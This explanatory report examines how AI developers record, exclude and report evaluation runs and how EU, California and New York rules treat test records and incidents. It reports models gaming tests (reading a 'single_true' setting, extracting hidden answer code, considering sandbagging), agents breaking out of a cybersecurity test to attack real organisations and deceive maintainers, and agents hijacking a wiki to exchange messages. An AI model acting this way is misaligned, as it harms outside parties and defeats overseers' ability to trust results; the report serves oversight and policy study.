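For the most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. It scored lower than the ordinary version on one protein test (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on another test (0.45 against 0.42). Both versions were below the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. OpenAI gives both scores for each test and says that its table shows the higher one for the protein test.

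OpenAI used transcripts to find a flaw in an older biology test, in which the model had to identify the proteins that would bind to a target. Each set of five proteins contained exactly one that would bind, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. Some interim versions of the model worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. It prints abridged and redacted transcript excerpts in other parts of the card, but only describes this finding.

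Developers also correct their cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 was corrected six days after publication to change a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to an unlimited budget. That is a large change in elicitation, because a model that scores low with a one-million limit may have run out of budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents kept getting better at cyberattacks as their budget grew, up to 50 million tokens.

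A developer may also argue from tests of an earlier model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) it had already assessed as very low. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. Such an argument can save a lot of testing, much as earlier approvals can when an aircraft maker modifies a certified design. But a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at one dangerous task, and any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over.

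In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing uncertainty created by recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

### A checklist for reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 questions in six groups. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) on chemical and biological capabilities.

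| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability |
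| Performance | An average or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did and how the developer recruited them, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts for later models, the time allowed for interpreting results, and notable disagreements |

If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the public report and show it to an independent body, such as a government institute. That body then confirms in the report that it has seen the material. The standard applies only to reporting, so a thorough description of a useless test could meet every requirement.

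The checklist includes the number of runs, but none of its 28 questions is about runs that the developer excluded or stopped early. In the battery example, the company could report nine runs, with their average and uncertainty, without mentioning the tenth.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the standard, compared three reports from spring 2025 with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled the differences. They also invited the companies to object.

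Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met for some test in at least one report, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. Developers met far fewer criteria on any single test. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned the conclusion.

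Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The o3 report gave results on an easy form of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one right answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later used a harder form, in which the model has to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Scores on the easier form had probably reached a ceiling. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat them on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test.

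The comparison covers only three reports, all older than the standard. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so reports from other companies were probably worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, and the Astra card partly supports this. OpenAI now uses the harder form of the virology test and explains where the expert scores come from. But it calls its thresholds for several new biology tests preliminary, and doesn't say when describing them whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores, which is one of the questions in STREAM.

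### Choosing among private versions

A developer can report every run of a model version accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which version to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could enter several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

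Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical versions, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true value.

For a dangerous capability, the company would be tempted to pick the lowest score instead. If all 27 versions have a true score of 55 and the threshold is 50, the lowest measured score will be about 35, so the model would appear safe. McCaslin and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues and warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing, but they give no example of a company that has done this.

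Since then, at least some reports have become clearer about which version produced which score. OpenAI gives results for both the ordinary and the helpful-only Astra, which helps, and reporting the higher of the two is the cautious choice. But its remark about interim versions in the protein-binding test shows that it had also tested others. Readers can't tell from published scores how many versions a developer tested, so they would need a register that covers versions as well as runs.

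### Reading the transcripts

Most tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, end in a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is too little information to support the conclusions people draw from it. A high score is supposed to show that the agent has a certain ability, that it would be useful outside the test, and that it is safe to use. Each of these steps can fail:

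- An agent may pass without having the ability. Some agents solved cybersecurity challenges by finding the answers in online write-ups. The opposite also happens, and a scoring error made one set of tasks understate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.
- An ability may be less useful than it seems. Nearly half of the code fixes that passed one well-known test would have been rejected by the people who maintain the software.
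- A pass may hide dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 considered giving wrong answers on purpose in a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. Its score was the same as if the thought had never occurred.

Kirgis and colleagues call the systematic study of such records log analysis, and they propose four principles for it.

1. Decide what the analysis is for. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, should above all avoid missing one, because a person can easily check a few false alarms. Someone estimating how a behaviour affects performance has to limit both kinds of error.
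2. Make sure that the record is complete enough. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing the instructions it received.
3. Write down how to classify the behaviour, and check the resulting labels against human judgement. The check should use transcripts that played no part in writing the criteria.
4. Find out how often the behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that they fail anyway, the cheating hasn't inflated the score. A claim that the behaviour causes success or failure needs an experiment, or something close to one.

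The researchers tried this on τ-Bench Airline, the simulated help desk, using results from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which the better agents did worse. Two AI judges then read the full records, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

A review of the 50 airline tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

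The average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% because the correction halved the number of tasks from 50 to 25. The models reliably passed about ten tasks on average both before (10.4) and after (10), so the higher score doesn't quite mean that they were twice as good as they had seemed. If someone repaired the 25 faulty tasks and ran them again, the models might pass none or all of them, so the average over all 50 could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

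The search was also one-sided because the AI judges were instructed to look only for failures that should have been passes. They would have missed a faulty task that let a bad answer pass. Drug laboratories have the same problem when only failing results trigger an investigation. However, Kirgis and colleagues documented a specific fault for each task they dropped, which is much better than dropping a task because the models did badly on it.

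They also checked how often each model gave in when a simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. This happens in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score doesn't measure this, and the two models had similar scores, so an airline that chose between them by score would have missed the difference.

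### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that the remedy for bad tests is better tests, but they argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents get more capable. Their case study supports this argument. Half the tasks in a widely used test were faulty, and people found the faults by reading the records.

A test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. A shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test may not exist outside it, and a dangerous intermediate step may do real harm there. This is the reply to those who argue that an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded.

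The objection about reliability and cost is harder to dismiss. Agents' records can run to millions of tokens, so people use AI judges to read them, and those judges make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished record is much easier than doing the task, and that people learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from paying for additional runs.

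Reviewers can differ on which tasks to flag. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of 50 tasks, while a team at Amazon that had separately examined the same tasks flagged 24, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 on that list and 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. GPT-5 is good enough for a first search, but a developer that let it decide which tasks to exclude would throw out nearly a quarter of the test unnecessarily.

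Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release transcripts by default when they publish results, with restricted access where necessary. They also propose common file formats and a public list of known faults in each test. Releasing transcripts carries hazards that need to be discussed separately.

### When the model cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into the exclusion problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, in June (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks, measures each task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The test had over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

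GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such runs as failures. This time it also worked out what would happen under two other rules.

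| Runs with cheating count as | Task length completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer reports that under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

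The rules can give very different results for the same task. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding without cheating in four runs, failing without cheating in two, and cheating in the other four. Its success rate is 40% if the runs with cheating count as failures, 67% if they are discarded, and 80% if they count as successes. The task is therefore too long for the model to complete half the time under the first rule, but not under the other two.

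Discarding the runs skews the result if the model cheats most on tasks it finds hard, because it removes many of the runs that would show where the model's ability ends. In this case it also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is the main reason the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. For some purposes, cheating should count as success. An authority worried about break-ins would want to know that a model can extract hidden information, even if the task was supposed to test something else.

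All three estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a legitimate success under every rule. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and readers can easily see why because it published them together. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but because its own measurement was too uncertain to settle the question, it relied mostly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared with it.

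The evaluation's independence was also limited because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change the evaluation's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

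### 122 runs and 19 unsanctioned actions

In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Incident Report* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

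| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI reports the most serious behaviour separately. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

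A reader needs the description of the worst case to see how serious the behaviour was, because the counts give a failed attempt to deceive someone the same weight as a minor breach. The reader also needs the counts, which show that most runs went as intended and whether the worst case happened in one run of ten or one of ten thousand. Counting actions alone would mislead, because most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

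In the table, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The five models with no unsanctioned actions averaged only about nine runs each, and nine runs without such an action are compatible with a rate of up to 28%.

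Some of the runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go outside the permitted limits to solve the task. AISI could have declared those runs invalid under a rule that excludes runs with a documented set-up error, as the battery company did with run 9. That would have been reasonable for measuring how well the models solve the challenge, but the agents still went outside the limits, and AISI notes that in some runs they did so even with the right instructions. A tester may therefore have to report a run even when it is invalid for the score.

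The score wouldn't have revealed the incident. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them all with automated scans and expert readers. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed.

AISI published a longer technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long, and plans to have METR review the incident independently. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

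More runs would help with the second question. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also released a tool that keeps repeating a test while the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. For rare, severe behaviour, a tester would have to set the stopping threshold carefully, because an estimate of zero can look stable after 50 clean runs, which are still compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

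## What AI laws and codes require about test records

Under the AI laws of the European Union and the American states, the developer assesses its own model and then has to tell an authority or the public something about how it did so, whereas in aircraft and drug approval an authority examines the evidence before the product goes on sale. How much the developer discloses depends on whether it must record its runs, how long it must keep the results, who receives them, whether it must show anomalous or excluded runs, and what it risks if it doesn't comply.

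### The European model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply, and its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers test records in much more detail than the Act does. Developers that don't sign the code must comply with the Act another way.

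A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report has to contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and what elicitation it used
- how the scores compare with human results, and across model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
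- any particular transcripts that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk"

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim report without delay, but that report only has to give the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes in the wider risk. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

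The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after release, but the chapter sets no retention period for the raw transcripts. The AI Office can ask for more random samples, but a developer that had deleted its transcripts could not supply them.

A developer is also exempt from outside evaluation and the public summary if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Anthropic made a similar kind of argument when it said that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable than an earlier model. Leaving out a few strong runs could help a developer qualify, because it would lower the reported score, and might therefore also remove the outside check.

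### What five random samples can show

Five samples are enough to show what a typical run looks like, but they will usually miss a rare one. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Five runs drawn at random would have had a 35% chance of including at least one of those ten, and a 4% chance of including the worst run. To have a 95% chance, the AI Office would need 31 samples to see at least one of the ten and 116 to see the worst run.

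So for rare, severe behaviour, the duty to hand over revealing transcripts matters more than the random samples. But the developer has to notice those transcripts first, and it decides which ones count as revealing.

The chapter doesn't mention invalid, aborted or excluded runs. The AI Office could argue that "all results" includes them, particularly as the chapter says its terms should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer could answer that a run with a faulty set-up is not a relevant result. It is also unclear whether the random samples must be drawn from a pool that includes such runs. If the battery company had to submit five of its ten runs at random, run 6 would have a 50% chance of being included, but no chance if the company first removed runs 6 and 9 from the pool.

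Outside evaluators offer some protection because they produce runs that the developer doesn't control. The chapter normally requires their involvement and forbids the developer to store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting access to the same model version lets outsiders repeat a developer's runs, which prevents the developer from reporting only the results it likes. They also criticise the code for leaving the required access vague. The chapter says 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the code appeared.

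Repeating the test may not reproduce a rare result either. If a model does something alarming once in 300 runs, there is only a 63% chance that it will do so again in another 300.

### The Commission's first requests

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

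The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not mention records of individual test runs.

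The requests could still be the best route to those records. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must specify the information required and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the AI Office asked for every run of an evaluation, including any the developer had excluded, a developer that left one out would be giving an incomplete answer. Not responding is less risky at first because, Euractiv reports, a company faces a fine for silence only after a further request.

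The AI Office has to know what to ask for, though. Makers of small petrol engines must at least declare that other test results exist, but the code requires no such declaration about AI test runs.

In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

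### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations). In it, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

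SB 53 doesn't require a list of runs, raw data or sample transcripts. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover a published score that depends on hidden exclusions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a large developer, defined in the law as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

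New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, required large developers to record and keep information on the tests and results they used to assess a model, in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, according to the National Law Review. It also required annual independent audits.

The amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, seems to have dropped the duty to keep replicable records. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the remaining duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the amendments also removed the audits and lowered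 the fines. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Even the original wording covered only the tests and results that a developer "used" in its assessment, so a developer that excluded a run could say it had not used it. The loss of that wording still matters, because a third party who repeated the test from the record might have got a different result and asked why.

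The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to ask for better test records, depending on the scope of its authority.

### Audits and voluntary guidance

Other measures from 2026 deal more with who checks developers than with what developers must record. California's SB 813 began as a proposal for state-recognised private bodies to certify the safety of AI models, and the state's AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public list of AI auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028.

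An auditor could find an excluded run that no published report mentions, but only if the developer kept a record of it. Drug laboratories must keep failing results for inspectors, but an AI auditor may find only the runs the developer thought worth saving.

In the United States, the closest thing to official advice on reporting evaluations is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It encourages evaluators to state their uncertainty, share details of the test and qualify their claims.

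The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that withheld a bad run from its auditor would face no penalty under the accord itself.

### When a severe test result counts as an incident

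A test result is evidence of what a model could do, while an incident has already happened. If a model shuts down a simulated power grid in 3 of 100 runs, that is a test result, because nobody has lost power. If the model shut down a real grid, that would be an incident.

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and it defines them by the harm they cause, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The code adds deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

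| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

No such deadline applies to the simulated grid. The developer would describe the result in its next model report, or update an existing report "within a reasonable amount of time" if the result undermined its case that the model was safe enough. Under the code, a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, can also be a reason to update the model report, but it doesn't require a separate report within days.

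If an agent breaks out of a test and into someone else's computers, the test result is also an incident. The Commission learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins before the public did, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI has also reported that its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

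Whether the Act covers such cases is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The exemption doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, even though a break-in at a real company has real-world effects. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

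Signatories to the code are expected to track and report incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. This is the more sensible rule, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But if the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to fine a developer that ignores this part of the code.

California's definition is narrower in most respects. A critical safety incident normally requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so a break-in that only exposed data would probably not qualify. However, even if nobody is hurt, it counts as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A developer might therefore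 have to report within 15 days that a model hid its actions from its monitors during an ordinary coding test.

One reason for this exclusion is that evaluators who try to provoke deception will often succeed, and reporting each case could overwhelm the state with paperwork, as happened to the FDA's cancer office. A reporting requirement might also discourage developers from running such tests. But the exclusion applies however severe or surprising the result was. US drug rules are stricter, since even a worrying animal study can require a report.

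New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its amended act adopts some of California's key definitions, so a severe result inside a contained test is unlikely to count as an incident in New York either.

### The main laws compared

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer record every run? | No, but it must document its evaluations | No | Apparently not |
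| How long must it keep results? | At least 10 years, as a description | 5 years for redacted information | The original duty to keep test records has apparently gone |
| Who receives them? | AI Office in full; the public gets a summary at most | The public gets summaries and results; the state gets summaries on internal use | The public and the state, in a form close to California's |
| Must it show anomalous runs? | Yes, if a transcript is important for understanding a systemic risk | Not individually | Apparently not |
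| Must it show excluded runs? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Apparently not |
| Is a severe result in a contained test an incident? | No, though it may require an updated model report | Generally not | Probably not |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

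## What these rules would need in order to work for AI testing

Some patients in a drug trial would have had a heart attack anyway, so a heart attack during the trial may have nothing to do with the drug. Tests of AI systems usually have no such background rate. If a model takes over a simulated power plant in one run out of 500, nothing else in the simulation could have done it. The model therefore has the ability, at least under the conditions of that run, although the other 499 runs show that it rarely succeeds.

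### When one success is enough

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified case may be enough reason to restrict access to the model, even if nobody knows how often the model would do this. But they warn against treating such a finding as a failure rate. Testers look for failures, and how many they find depends on their skill, patience and budget.

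*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a single success should count. Suppose a test procedure wrongly reports a success for 5% of models that lack an ability, and almost always finds the ability in models that have it. A success that the testers can reproduce then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/0.05, or 20. If the ability rarely shows itself and the procedure finds it in only one in five models that have it, a success still multiplies the odds by about four, while a clean result barely changes them.

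How often the model gives harmful answers is a separate question, and finding only one can even be evidence of a lower rate. Kaur compares two possible rates, 1% and 0.5%. In 520 prompts, the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and the lower rate two or three. Finding exactly one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate.

### Cheating, grading errors and luck

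A recorded success may not show the ability the test was supposed to measure. For example, the model may have found the answer in the test's own files, although this may show a different dangerous ability.

Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. If an automatic grader wrongly passes one failed run in 500, a model that fails all 500 runs still has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success. But a person can easily check a handful of successes, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough. Palia and colleagues add that the check should cover what changed, because an agent's claim that it issued a refund doesn't prove that any money moved. After a simulated break-in, the tester can often rerun the model's attack program without the model, and if the program works, that confirms the grade.

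Luck is harder to define. A model that guesses a four-digit code has shown no skill, but a break-in that takes 40 correct steps is very unlikely to be an accident. Some researchers set a minimum success rate. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability only if the chance of success on each attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between one in 1,000 and one in 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a minimum rate to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses".

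Such limits are reasonable for studying how models learn, but they can mislead about danger. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000. An attacker can exploit this if they can tell which attempt worked. That is usually obvious with a break-in, but someone with 499 wrong recipes for a toxin and one right one has to know enough to identify it. A rare success is therefore stronger evidence of danger in computer security than in chemistry or biology.

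### Counting runs

An authority can't act on a verified success that it never hears about, so it needs a register of all runs started, with a definition of what counts as a run. Kaur notes that an expert who asks a model 100 questions, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial, not 100. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 illustrates a related problem. It reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. If each of the four prompts drew at least one bad response, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of responses.

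Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that low cost makes registration more necessary, in reply to some economists who doubt it is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. The expense of recruiting human volunteers limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try, but that limit almost disappears with AI. Vaccaro tried 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Her paper is about behavioural research, but a developer could search through versions of a safety test in the same way.

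A more practical objection is that engineers start a test many times while building it, and most of those runs crash. The test software could register each run automatically, and the engineers could label the early ones as development runs. Vaccaro's template similarly includes a question about how many prompts and models a researcher tried before settling on the final design. If the register showed 3,000 development runs and 500 test runs, an authority could ask why there were so many development runs, even if it read none of them.

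The register must also be hard to alter. *AI Identity* (2026) describes logs in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who changes entry 212 breaks the link to entry 213. The owner could still rebuild the entire log unless the authority regularly receives the latest fingerprint.

A developer could also run a test on a computer that isn't connected to the register. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes trusted hardware that lets outsiders verify a test without seeing the model or the data, although they have to trust the hardware's maker. If an authority accepted only results verified this way, a developer couldn't submit a result from a secret run but could still hide a bad result from one, so the authority would still need inspections and penalties for false statements.

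### Recording the model and the elicitation

A test result is specific to the model, prompts, tools and time used, so the record has to identify all of them. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the settings and the limit on retries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also calls for the settings the tester actually used, the failures and retries, and the time and reason for each departure from the plan.

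Even a complete list of techniques doesn't show whether they worked. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose experts testing for a day find the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, and wrongly report it in one out of ten that don't. If they then find nothing in a new model, the odds that it has the ability fall by a factor of nine. If they still found the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, but wrongly reported it in 85% of those that don't, finding nothing would lower the odds only by a factor of 1.5. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

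Developers may object that their elicitation methods are valuable and could be dangerous if misused. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that ways of drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Developers can give those details to the authority and publish only the result of the positive control. For example, reporting that the procedure found the ability in nine of ten reference models would inform the public while giving an attacker almost no help.

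### Deciding which runs are invalid

Someone who already knows the results can usually find a reason to exclude the bad ones. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to prevent this. The researchers saved their exclusion rules in a time-stamped repository and started the main series of tests 18 seconds later. The test log recorded which version of the rules and software was used, so faking this order would have required fabricating hours of logs.

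This proves that the rules came before those tests, but it doesn't rule out a rehearsal. A developer could run the test privately, write rules that exclude the awkward runs, then run it again. A run register would expose the rehearsal, so each safeguard is much stronger with the other.

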